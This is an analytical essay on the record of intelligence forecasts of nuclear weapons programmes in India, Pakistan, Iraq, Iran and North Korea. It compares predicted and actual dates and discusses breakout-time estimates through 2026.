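Several warnings preceded India's first test. In June 1968 Canadian inspectors at Trombay found data suggesting that India was working towards a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). In late 1971 and early 1972 secret sources told American intelligence that a test was close. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes what happened to these reports.

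| Written | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| January 1972 | State Department intelligence | India could probably hide preparations for an underground test |
| February 1972 | State Department intelligence | Decision to test unlikely for some months, perhaps years |
| June 1972 | Ryohei Murata, Japanese diplomat | India has decided to test, in the Rajasthan desert |
| August 1972 | Agreed estimate | Chances of a decision to test "roughly even" |
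| April 1973 | John Pinajian, US atomic energy representative in India | India "may well have decided" to test |
| January 1974 | US embassy | Early test less likely than in previous years |

Murata was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but American officials discounted the report because it was not the Japanese foreign ministry's official view. Pinajian became suspicious because Indian officials refused access to important people and laboratories. Analysts had also asked for satellite photographs but did not have photographic interpreters study them. The Archive infers that the photographs covered the desert where India tested.

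In August 1972 the agencies thought India could have a device ready between a few days and a year after deciding to make one. George Perkovich, a specialist on the Indian programme, infers that work on the components had begun that spring and that the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved the final preparations in September. The test came 20 months later, so the analysts had overestimated how quickly India could act. The test still surprised them. Anyone who expected it within a year of the decision may have been reassured when 1973 passed without one.

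An internal review in July 1974 criticised the August 1972 estimate for "waffling judgments" and argued that the odds of a decision to test should have been 60–40 in favour, rather than even. That would have improved the estimate's Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16. The agencies' worse mistake was to write less and less about the Indian programme after the estimate. Even odds on a decision that could lead to a test within days should have prompted them to look harder. The review found "no sense of urgency" and concluded that analysts had each assumed somebody else was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions.

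A more accurate estimate of the odds of an Indian nuclear test might not have changed American policy. In September 1972 officials sent Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, a study of ways to discourage a test, and it sat on his desk without action. Nixon and Kissinger had little interest in proliferation, and the agencies followed the two men's priorities.

India called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", as the CIA had suggested in 1965 that it might. In August 1974 the agencies thought India would probably begin producing a few weapons in secret, but their forecast was again too early. In 1976 a second review found that the first review's recommendations had had little effect.

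### The surprise of 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like test preparations at Pokhran, the site of India's 1974 nuclear test. The pictures were "as clear as mud", according to documents published by Burr (2013), and the State Department's intelligence bureau eventually predicted that India would not test. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, writes that India had been preparing a test and stopped under American pressure. The warning may be why India did not test, so it should not count as a false alarm.

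The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party came to power in India after promising in the 1998 election to "induct" nuclear weapons into the country's arsenal. On 13 April, four weeks before India conducted nuclear tests, the CIA suggested in a paper on the new government's problems that no change of policy was imminent, and hardly mentioned nuclear weapons.

Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the review of the failure to predict India's 1998 tests, said that analysts had refused to believe the BJP would keep its election pledge. That public pledge was the best evidence of India's intent, whereas in 1974 analysts had little access to Indira Gandhi's small circle of advisers. They had some reason to doubt the pledge, because earlier Indian governments had come close to testing several times and pulled back. But those episodes also showed that India could prepare a test whenever its leaders wanted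 one, and that it had held back only because they were unwilling to face the consequences.

### Pakistan and the French plant

In 1965 Pakistan's foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his people would "eat grass" if necessary to match an Indian bomb. In early 1972, after Pakistan lost a war to India, Bhutto, by then president, secretly decided to seek a bomb. In 1973 his government began negotiating with a French firm for a reprocessing plant, which could separate plutonium from the spent fuel of a power reactor at Karachi. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), American intelligence apparently did not seriously consider the prospect of a Pakistani bomb until after India's test.

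| Written | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | State Department | With foreign help, material for a device by 1977 and a test shortly afterwards |
| August 1974 | Agreed US estimate | Not before 1980, and only with "extensive foreign assistance" |
| March 1975 | India's Joint Intelligence Committee | A first explosion possible in four to five years |
| December 1975 | Agreed US estimate | As early as 1978, given a reprocessing plant |
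| April 1978 | CIA | Even a very crude device "probably many years away" |
| January 1979 | US intelligence | One plutonium device by 1982; a uranium bomb test by 1983, more likely 1984 |

The State Department's *Pakistan's Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974) said that Pakistan would probably need several more years to build a bomb if nobody gave it the technology.

The analysts had good reasons to watch plutonium. Pakistan already had a reactor and was openly trying to buy the plant it still needed to obtain plutonium, which was central to most nuclear arsenals. They had also wrongly expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but that mistake does not seem to have made them more careful. In August 1974 they acknowledged that a country could secretly build a gas centrifuge plant to enrich uranium, but they thought this "highly unlikely" to happen "without our getting some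 indications of it" and did not discuss whether the indications might come too late.

In December 1975 the agencies gave the earliest technically feasible date for a simple device in eight countries. Besides Pakistan, these were South Africa (1976 to 1978), Argentina and Taiwan (1978), South Korea (1979), Brazil and Yugoslavia (1980) and Iran (1982). They considered enrichment only for South Africa. None of the eight had a bomb by the date given, so earliest possible dates are a poor guide to which countries will go ahead.

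For Pakistan, the date depended on the French plant. France became worried about the sale and proposed changing the plant so that its product could not be used in a weapon. Pakistan's new military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, refused. The French concluded that he wanted a bomb and withdrew in 1978. In April of that year, before France had decided, the CIA wrote that without the plant the odds of any explosive programme would "sharply diminish". It thought a crude substitute could take Pakistan five years to build.

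This was a sensible estimate of when Pakistan could get plutonium, but it was badly wrong about when Pakistan could have a bomb, because Khan was already buying parts for an enrichment plant. The French withdrawal improved relations between Washington and Pakistan, and on 2 October 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Pakistanis that the United States could resume aid. Four days later Joseph Nye, another State Department official, told Senator John Glenn that there were signs Pakistan was trying to acquire centrifuges.

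Indian analysts missed the centrifuges for longer. *Hubris, Biases, and Overlearning* (Joshi, 2022) shows that they judged Pakistan by India's own experience. Indian scientists had found uranium enrichment very difficult, so in 1975 the Joint Intelligence Committee discounted this route for Pakistan. In 1976 the committee noticed Pakistan's interest in a West German enrichment process, but expected the West German government to block the sale. It also expected international safeguards, which were hurting India's own programme, to hold Pakistan back. It did not confirm that Pakistan had centrifuge technology until April 1979.

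Joshi describes India as essentially ignorant of Pakistan's nuclear intentions in the early 1970s. But the National Security Archive reports that intelligence about Bhutto's 1972 decision had reached Indira Gandhi. Both accounts could be right if the prime minister did not pass the information on to the committee.

### What Khan brought from the Netherlands

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves outwards, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. In the Netherlands, Khan stole plans for a centrifuge plant from URENCO, a European enrichment company. By 1975 the Dutch suspected that he was a spy, and that year he moved to Pakistan.

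The plans saved Pakistan from inventing the centrifuge itself and showed what to buy. Khan and his associates ordered equipment from European companies, much of it "dual use" equipment that also had ordinary industrial uses. For example, they needed high-frequency inverters to supply the centrifuges with electricity. British officials found out about these orders but acted too late to stop them, and the Pakistanis soon learned to make copies. Khan did not have the Dutch designs that stopped the centrifuges from vibrating until they crashed, so his engineers had to solve that difficult problem themselves. Even with the stolen plans, Pakistan took about eight years after Khan's return to produce enough uranium for a bomb.

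British customs officers noticed a pattern of suspicious purchases, which led to the discovery of Pakistan's enrichment programme in 1978. No declassified document shows when Britain told the United States. In January 1979 American officials found that they had intelligence going back to 1977 about Pakistani attempts to import critical components. By then analysts thought that Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology, and that export controls could only "marginally complicate" its work.

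The agencies greatly improved their estimate in nine months, mainly by learning what Pakistan was buying. Once they knew the route, they expected Pakistan to be able to test a uranium bomb by 1983 or, more probably, 1984. That estimate was good. The National Security Archive, citing the nuclear analyst David Albright, dates Pakistan's first sufficient stock of enriched uranium to 1983. During the next two years Pakistan "cold tested" a device, checking that its components worked without causing a nuclear explosion.

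The estimate looks much worse when judged against Pakistan's first nuclear test, which came in May 1998, after India's second series of tests. A forecast of a test in 1984 was therefore 14 years too early. Pakistan had reasons to wait. In October 1979 its foreign minister, Agha Shahi, told American officials that the value of a nuclear capability lay "in its possession, not in its use".

Joshi argues that early detection might have allowed India or the United States to stop the programme. The Dutch probably had the best chance, in 1975, when Khan was still in the Netherlands. By March 1979, nine months before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and made Pakistan's help valuable, American officials thought the prospects for any approach were "poor".

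### Help from China

In 1965 State Department analysts predicted that if Pakistan sought a bomb, it would turn to China, India's other adversary. But when Pakistani defence and science advisers visited China that year, the analysts thought both countries would consider nuclear weapons cooperation too risky, according to Burr's *Questions Pondered by State Department Intelligence in Recently Declassified Reports*. One of the visitors was the physicist Abdus Salam, who later played a central part in Pakistan's decision to build a bomb. In 1975 Indian analysts called Chinese help a "remote" possibility, but one to watch.

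In the late 1970s the CIA obtained evidence suggesting, and later confirming, that China had given Pakistan weapons design information. Officials in Washington were slow to accept this. In September 1979 Charles Van Doren, a senior arms control official, still did not believe that China was helping Pakistan.

Chinese help shortened the last stage of Pakistan's work on a nuclear weapon and so brought forward the date when it could have one. The State Department had estimated that Pakistan would need several extra years to develop a device alone, and Indian analysts had thought the explosive trigger would be the main obstacle. Help with the design would also have made Pakistan less dependent on a test of its own, making it harder for outsiders to tell when it had a weapon.

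### Estimates that nobody wanted to act on

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of its enrichment plant. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet forces. The White House sought to waive the sanctions as long as Pakistan did not test a bomb. By April 1980 the CIA reported that Pakistani officials believed Washington had become "reconciled" to their programme. Congress agreed to the waiver after Ronald Reagan became president.

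In July 1982, after a rise in secret Pakistani purchases, Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront Zia with what Walters called "incontrovertible intelligence". The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that publicity about the purchases could have endangered American aid. From 1985 the law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, did so until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. The word "possess" made certification easier, since a country that keeps a bomb unassembled can claim not to have one.

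Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, draws on eight case histories to argue that a lack of timely intelligence is rarely why governments fail to act against proliferation. Sokolski writes that American intelligence understood Pakistan's progress well, but that policymakers had other priorities. This is a fair account of the years after 1978, but it does not fit 1974 to 1978. In that period American officials were willing to act, and they put considerable effort into stopping the French plant because their analysts had wrongly identified it as Pakistan's route to a bomb.

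The agencies also wanted to protect their sources. In November 1978 the CIA worried that an American protest would show Pakistan how much the agency knew. Sokolski adds that protecting sources on Khan made the case harder to discuss publicly.

### Libya, Iran and North Korea

Khan built the network to buy equipment for Pakistan and later used it to supply other countries. It sold centrifuge technology to Iran and North Korea, which both went on to build enrichment plants. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant with about 10,000 centrifuges and also received drawings of a bomb.

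In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, and inspectors could then see what it had bought. In February 2004, nearly 29 years after the Dutch first became suspicious of him, Khan confessed on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology.

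Libya had assembled only small groups of centrifuges and was far from having a bomb. An analyst who knew everything it had ordered, and assumed that it could use the equipment as Pakistan had, would have predicted a bomb far too early. American intelligence analysts did better by looking at how Libya ran its programme. In a report published by Burr (2013) in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, they described "poor leadership" and no coherent planning. They thought Libya "highly unlikely" to have a nuclear weapons capability within ten years, and it never acquired one.

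Foreign supply can therefore make forecasts wrong in either direction. Pakistan had a bomb sooner than a forecast based on its own industry would have predicted, because it could buy or steal what it could not make. But a forecast that counts on foreign supply can be too early if the seller withdraws, as France did, or if the buyer cannot make the equipment work. Pakistan had engineers who could copy an inverter and stop a centrifuge from shaking itself apart, while Libya had no comparable group and could not buy that expertise from a dealer.

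The State Department's June 1974 note dealt with this uncertainty well by estimating separately how long Pakistan would need with and without foreign bomb technology. To choose between two such estimates, analysts have to know what the state is getting from abroad, and they may learn this sooner from its suppliers than from the state itself. Pakistan's purchases came to light in Britain in 1978, about five years before Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

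## Iraq and Iran, 1981–2026

In the 1980s Iraq built a large nuclear weapons programme that Western intelligence missed, and in 2002 American analysts wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted it. American and Israeli officials have predicted dates for an Iranian bomb since the early 1990s. By 2013 Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb within months, but as of December 2026 there was no public evidence that it had built one.

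### How close Iraq was

In 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a half-built Iraqi reactor. Jacques Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) that the reactor was not a real threat, and that anger at the raid made Iraqi scientists eager to carry out Saddam Hussein's order to build a bomb in secret.

Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War of 1991, said in a speech on 26 August 2002 that senior analysts had told him before the war that Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a nuclear bomb. He said it turned out to have been perhaps within a year of one. The discovery of large, well-stocked secret plants after the war had led many observers to similar conclusions, and some thought Iraq had needed only a few months.

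The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear plants, disagreed, concluding in 1997 that Iraq could not have had a bomb made with its own material before 1994. Officials in Washington thought the agency complacent, but Hymans thinks it overestimated Iraq's capability. Over nearly a decade, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. Hymans blames the leadership, which distrusted and divided its scientists and came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers.

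People disagree partly because they meant different bombs. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a single bomb within a few months, using highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied in the 1970s. Anyone who read the plans could have concluded that Iraq was months away, but the work ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. The IAEA's date was the earliest possible one for a bomb made from Iraqi uranium, so Hymans could be right that the real date would have been later.

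Hymans also argues that Saddam had given up on his nuclear scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait, because he did not wait for their bomb and later kept them in their buildings as human shields. The crash programme is evidence against this, since a government that had lost faith in its scientists is unlikely to have started one.

If the IAEA was right, the analysts' estimate was much more accurate than Cheney suggested. Their range of five to ten years from 1990 meant 1995 to 2000, which starts only a year after the IAEA's earliest date. The analysts had missed most of the programme, but Iraq ran it so badly that their estimate may still have been about right.

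### The false alarm of 2002

Many officials in Washington concluded instead that Iraq had nearly built a bomb without anyone noticing. According to Hymans, the fear of finding out too late next time was a key reason for the decision to invade Iraq in 2003.

In a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear programme at about the time United Nations inspectors left in December 1998. They thought Iraq could make a weapon within several months to a year if it got fissile material from abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 if it had to produce its own. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and declined to give a timeline for "activities it does not now see happening".

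The bureau was right. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) quotes a presidential commission that found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Nobody can test the 2007 to 2009 forecast directly because of the invasion, but the forecast was an overestimate because Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme.

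The agencies' dates were fairly cautious, and the earlier one depended on a purchase that nobody had detected. Their main mistake was thinking that Iraq had a programme at all. They had missed one in the 1980s, so they were ready to believe that Iraq was hiding another, and a lack of evidence did little to reassure them.

The evidence that analysts overcorrected is stronger for Iraq than for the period after the Soviet test of 1949, because Cheney publicly cited the earlier underestimate of Iraq's nuclear program as a reason to expect the worst. But he was arguing for action against Iraq, and his speech does not show how the analysts reached their conclusions.

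### Thirty years of dates for Iran

American analysts were considering whether Iran would build a nuclear bomb before the 1979 revolution. In 1974 they had "no doubt" that Iran would follow if the Shah was still alive in the mid-1980s and other countries, particularly India, had gone ahead with nuclear weapons. The Shah lost power in the revolution and died in 1980, so the condition was never met.

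Most of the pre-2005 estimates below, and Meir Dagan's 2011 estimate, come from either Peterson's timeline of warnings, *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* (2011), or The Forward's 2009 article *With Each New Assessment, Iran's Nuclear Clock Is Reset*.

| Made | Source | Date predicted | For what, and on what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1992 | Task force of House Republicans | Already | Nearly all the parts for two or three weapons |
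| 1992 | Robert Gates, CIA director | 1995–1997 | Programme could be "a serious problem" |
| 1992 | Shimon Peres, Israeli foreign minister | By 1999 | Nuclear warheads |
| 1995 | Senior Israeli official | About 2000 | A bomb, unless a foreign power interrupts the programme |
| 1995 | Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli member of parliament | 1998–2000 | Ability to produce a weapon |
| 1995 | William Perry, US defence secretary, and Yitzhak Rabin, Israeli prime minister | 2002–2010 | A bomb |
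| May 2005 | Agreed US estimate | Unlikely before the early to mid-2010s | A bomb |
| November 2007 | Agreed US estimate | 2010–2015, or late 2009 at the earliest | Ability to produce material for one bomb |
| March 2009 | Amos Yadlin, head of Israeli military intelligence | 2010 | What Iran needs for a crude device |
| January 2011 | Meir Dagan, departing head of Mossad | Not until 2015 | A weapon |
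| 2013 | Israeli intelligence | 2015–2016 at the earliest | A first bomb |
| 2015 | US intelligence | About a year after a decision | A bomb, under the 2015 agreement |
| Before June 2025 | Mossad | 15 days | A crude device, if Iran decides to build one |
| Before June 2025 | US intelligence | Three to six months | A bomb, if Iran decides to build one |
| After June 2025 | US intelligence | Nine months to a year | A bomb, if Iran decides to build one |

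Lists of failed predictions can contain mistakes. Peterson's timeline first dated Netanyahu's statement to 1992, and Opinio Juris' *Yet Another Estimate of When Iran Will Have the Bomb* (2013) repeated that year. The corrected version of the timeline, the Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?*, gives 1995. The wrong date makes the forecast's error look three years larger than it was.

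American and Israeli analysts often drew different dates from the same raw data. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, told The Forward that people who might be the target of a bomb look at the worst case. David Albright, an American physicist who studies nuclear programmes, considered the Israeli assessments honest but complained that "it's always one year away". Israel also had a reason to publicise alarming dates. A foreign ministry official told McClatchy Newspapers that intelligence had been "half the battle in convincing the world" and persistence the other half.

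### Capability and intent in the 2007 estimate

In May 2005 the American agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Iran* (2007), the published summary of a new National Intelligence Estimate, opens with the agencies' high-confidence judgement that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007. They did not know whether it intended to develop nuclear weapons, but thought it was at least keeping the option open.

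US intelligence agencies hardly changed their estimate of when Iran would be able to build a nuclear weapon. They thought Iran would probably be able to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb between 2010 and 2015, and that late 2009 was possible but "very unlikely". The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to be able to produce enough before 2013.

The agencies could reverse their judgement of Iran's intent and keep their dates because Iran was still enriching uranium. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret uranium work, which excluded the declared enrichment that Iran had resumed in January 2006. Iran could therefore stop designing a bomb and still get closer to having one by running centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment plant.

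Most readers noticed only the opening sentence. President George W. Bush called it "eye-popping" and thought it weakened support for new sanctions, while Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, claimed a "great victory". Treverton faults the agencies for not saying in the summary that Iran's progress towards a bomb depended mainly on how fast it accumulated fissile material.

Bush wondered whether the analysts had underestimated Iran because they were trying so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq, but the timing counts against this. The agencies had already tightened their procedures when they judged, in a draft finished in June 2007, that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. They changed their minds after receiving new intelligence, which they checked for signs that Iran had planted it. Treverton writes that later information tended to confirm that Iran had halted its weapons program.

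The forecast of Iran's capability was also accurate. By October 2013, within the predicted period, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb in two to three months.

### Calculating breakout time

Breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium a state has, how highly enriched it is and how many centrifuges the state can use. According to Iran International, a news outlet, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent just before the Israeli attack of 13 June 2025. One weapon requires about 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

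Those 25 kilograms contain 22.5 kilograms of uranium-235 (25 × 0.9). If none went to waste, Iran would need 37.5 kilograms of its 60 per cent uranium (22.5 ÷ 0.6). In practice, some uranium-235 stays in the waste. Assuming the waste is still 20 per cent uranium-235, the amount needed rises to about 44 kilograms. The whole stock would then be enough for ten bombs, which agrees with the IAEA's figure.

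CSIS cites an estimate that nine cascades, or linked groups, of advanced centrifuges could enrich 400 kilograms of this stock to weapons grade in 60 days. That would be enough material for about nine bombs, or one every six or seven days. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb.

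The last step is quick because a plant has done most of the work by the time its uranium reaches 60 per cent. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. The plant has to remove about 988 of the others to reach 60 per cent, and only about four more to reach 90 per cent.

Breakout time is an estimate of how quickly a state could produce enough material for a bomb once its leaders decided to, so a short breakout time does not predict that the state will build one. In March 2022 an American official said Iran could produce enough material in as little as a week. When Israel attacked more than three years later, inspectors had still not reported that Iran was doing so. American intelligence judged in 2025 that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not decided to build a bomb.

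Building the weapon itself would take longer. In April 2022 American officials thought it would take about a year. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said "several months" but did not explain his assumptions. Breakout estimates normally assumed that Iran would take the fastest route and use its declared plants, where inspectors would probably notice. American officials had judged that Iran was more likely to use secret plants.

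### The agreement of 2015

In 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, enriched to 3.67 per cent. This cap and the limits on centrifuges were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years. The Congressional Research Service describes breakout time as a stand-in for Iran's wider ability to build nuclear weapons, one that negotiators could discuss without revealing secret intelligence.

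American intelligence estimated that the other work on a bomb would also take a year, but that Iran could do it while producing the material, so the total was still about a year. The estimate for a complete weapon had also been as much as a year in October 2013, before the restrictions. By these estimates, the agreement did little to lengthen the time to a finished bomb. It gave other governments more time to react mainly by lengthening the production of material, the stage that inspectors could watch.

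President Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in July 2019. American officials later said that even a return to the agreement would not restore the full year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

Before the strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). CSIS reports that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, estimated 15 days. Much of the difference arose because the Americans were estimating the time to a weapon Iran could deliver, and the Israelis the time to a crude device. When Netanyahu, by then prime minister, announced the attack, he said Iran could produce a weapon within months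 or a year. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that he offered no evidence that Iran had decided to produce one.

The United States joined Israel's attack on Iran on 21 June 2025. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, but officials disagreed widely about how long it had delayed Iran's nuclear program. The Defense Intelligence Agency first estimated a delay of months. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years" and the Pentagon "one to two years", while Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could resume enrichment within months.

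Some of these officials were answering different questions. Rebuilding three large plants might take years, but Iran would not need all of them to make one bomb. CSIS estimated that Iran could produce material for a weapon in one to three months if it still had its 60 per cent enriched uranium and enough spare centrifuges. Without that uranium, it would need at least six to twelve months. American intelligence agencies settled on an estimate of nine months to a year for a finished bomb, which implies a delay of about six months.

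A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme. A few days later, Grossi said he saw no structured effort to make nuclear weapons and answered "no" when asked whether Iran had been days or weeks from a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026). In May, after two months of war, American intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. The campaign had concentrated on conventional forces, and Iran was believed to have kept its uranium.

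In a memorandum with the United States that June, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. American intelligence nevertheless believed that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, wanted them more than his father had, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), relaying a New York Times report. Officials cautioned that much of the evidence about his views came from before the war. He also reportedly wanted a long-range missile warhead, which would take longer to build than a crude device. If both claims are right, Iran has become more likely to build a bomb but may not build one sooner.

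By October 2026 the Congressional Research Service considered the current estimate of how long Iran would need to be unclear, although American and Iranian officials had said that year that Iran had not resumed enrichment. In November the IAEA told member states that it did not know exactly where an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan was, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had not seen the 60 per cent enriched uranium for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kilograms of it may be buried at Isfahan. The bombing probably increased the time Iran would need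 to build a weapon, but without inspections any estimate of that time is much less certain.

The Jerusalem Post reported in *IDF to present Katz with Iran assessment* that Israeli military intelligence was due to brief the defence minister on Iran in early December, amid warnings that time was running out for another strike.

### Why the date kept receding

Critics see the record on Iran as decades of false alarms, which is accurate for one period. In a different period, sabotage, sanctions, diplomacy and Iran's own choices prevented a bomb that would otherwise have come, as defenders of the estimates can argue.

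Most of the forecasts from the 1990s were too early. Peres's and Netanyahu's dates had both passed by the end of 2000, before Iran halted its weapons work in 2003, the United Nations imposed sanctions in 2006 and the Stuxnet computer virus damaged Iranian centrifuges. American pressure on Iran's suppliers came early enough to matter, and The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1997 that it had helped push the expected date back to eight or ten years away. But Natanz was still under construction in 2003, and Iran was still having serious trouble running its centrifuges in late 2007. Pressure on suppliers seems unlikely to account for all of that delay. Later events also don't excuse the House Republicans' error, since they said Iran already had nearly all the parts.

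Hymans attributes Iran's slow progress to bad management, as in Iraq, and in 2013 he took Israel's later estimated date for an Iranian bomb as a sign of it. Bad management may explain much of the delay up to 2013, but it cannot explain why Iran did not produce the material for a bomb in 2022, when it could have done so in a week.

From 2013 onwards, Iranian choice and foreign pressure are the better explanation. The American agencies believed that Iran had halted its weapons work in 2003 mainly because of international scrutiny. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, suggested that the American invasion of Iraq might have frightened Iran's leaders. If he was right, the invasion, which the United States launched partly because of a false estimate, helped to delay Iran's programme.

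Iran's delay in building an intercontinental missile may also be partly a matter of choice. In 1999 American analysts thought the United States would probably face such a missile from Iran by 2015. After the 2015 agreement, Iran announced that it would limit its missiles to a range of 2,000 kilometres. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran might need until 2035 or later to build a force of up to 60 intercontinental missiles, if it decided to try. The limit may explain some of the delay since it was announced, but it cannot explain why the 1999 forecast was wrong, because Iran still had no intercontinental missile when it announced the limit.

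A forecaster can excuse any missed date by arguing that the warning changed the outcome. One check is to estimate how long each interruption delayed the program. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in October 2003 and resumed it in January 2006, a little over two years later. Adding that delay to the Israeli official's date of about 2000 gives about 2002, when Iran was still building its main enrichment plant.

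Foreign attacks can also lead a country to acquire a bomb sooner. According to Hymans, the 1981 raid spurred on Iraq's programme, and the Arms Control Association warned in July 2025 that the strikes might make Iran more determined to build a weapon. The reports about Mojtaba Khamenei do not show that the strikes had this effect, since much of the intelligence on his views predates the war.

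## North Korea's bomb and long-range missiles, 1990–2026

North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006 and its first intercontinental missile on 4 July 2017. American analysts thought as early as 1993 that it probably had a bomb or two, and in 1999 they forecast that it would have an intercontinental missile by 2015. That forecast was off by only about 18 months, yet the 2017 missile flights surprised American officials.

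### One or two bombs

| Written | Source | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| May 1983 | CIA | No basis for believing North Korea has the facilities or materials for a bomb |
| April 1984 | CIA | A reactor under construction could make significant amounts of weapons-grade plutonium |
| July 1991 | Agreed estimate | A plutonium device possible in two to five years |
| February 1992 | Robert Gates, CIA director | A weapon in "a few months to a couple of years" |
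| November 1993 | Agreed estimate | Better than even chance that North Korea already has one or two bombs |
| November 2002 | CIA | North Korea has one or possibly two bombs |

*North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher 2019), a history by a former CIA analyst, shows that for seven years after finding the reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, the agencies would not say what it was for. In 1986 the CIA thought North Korea was unlikely to put a mainly military reactor at a known research centre and also agree to open it to inspectors. This was too cautious, given that North Korea had asked China to share its nuclear secrets soon after the Chinese nuclear test of 1964.

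In December 1991 the agencies began to treat a North Korean weapons programme as a fact. Froscher finds no new technical evidence in the declassified papers to explain the change. It may have happened because the agencies discovered after the Gulf War how much of Iraq's programme they had missed, which left analysts determined not to underestimate another country. If so, their fear of underestimating made them more accurate about North Korea, though it later helped to mislead them about Iraq.

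The estimate of one or two bombs was based on an estimate of how much plutonium North Korea had. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams from a few damaged fuel rods, far too little for a bomb. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) explains why the inspectors doubted this. Purified plutonium slowly produces americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was purified. Samples from Yongbyon suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but it had declared only the 1990 work. The plutonium in the waste also differed from the declared plutonium, which implied that North Korea had processed more fuel than it had reported.

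The inspectors could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. The larger figures depended on a 1989 reactor shutdown, when North Korea might have had time to remove fuel. Les Aspin, the American defence secretary, said the shutdown lasted 100 days, but another official later put it closer to 70. Judging by similar British reactors, 70 days might have been enough to unload half of the 50 tonnes of fuel. Albright estimated that each tonne held about 0.285 kilograms of plutonium, so half the fuel contained about 7 kilograms and all of it about 14. His final range was 6 to 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The agencies' maximum was 12 kilograms, according to Deseret News' *Dilemma Deepens over N. Korea's Nuclear Status* (1993).

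The British comparison was shaky. North Korea told inspectors that emptying the reactor in 1994 would take two months, and several American and IAEA officials expected it to take considerably longer. It took less than one month, with the help of an unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. An IAEA official said the machine had arrived only a few weeks earlier. If so, it could not have sped up any unloading in 1989.

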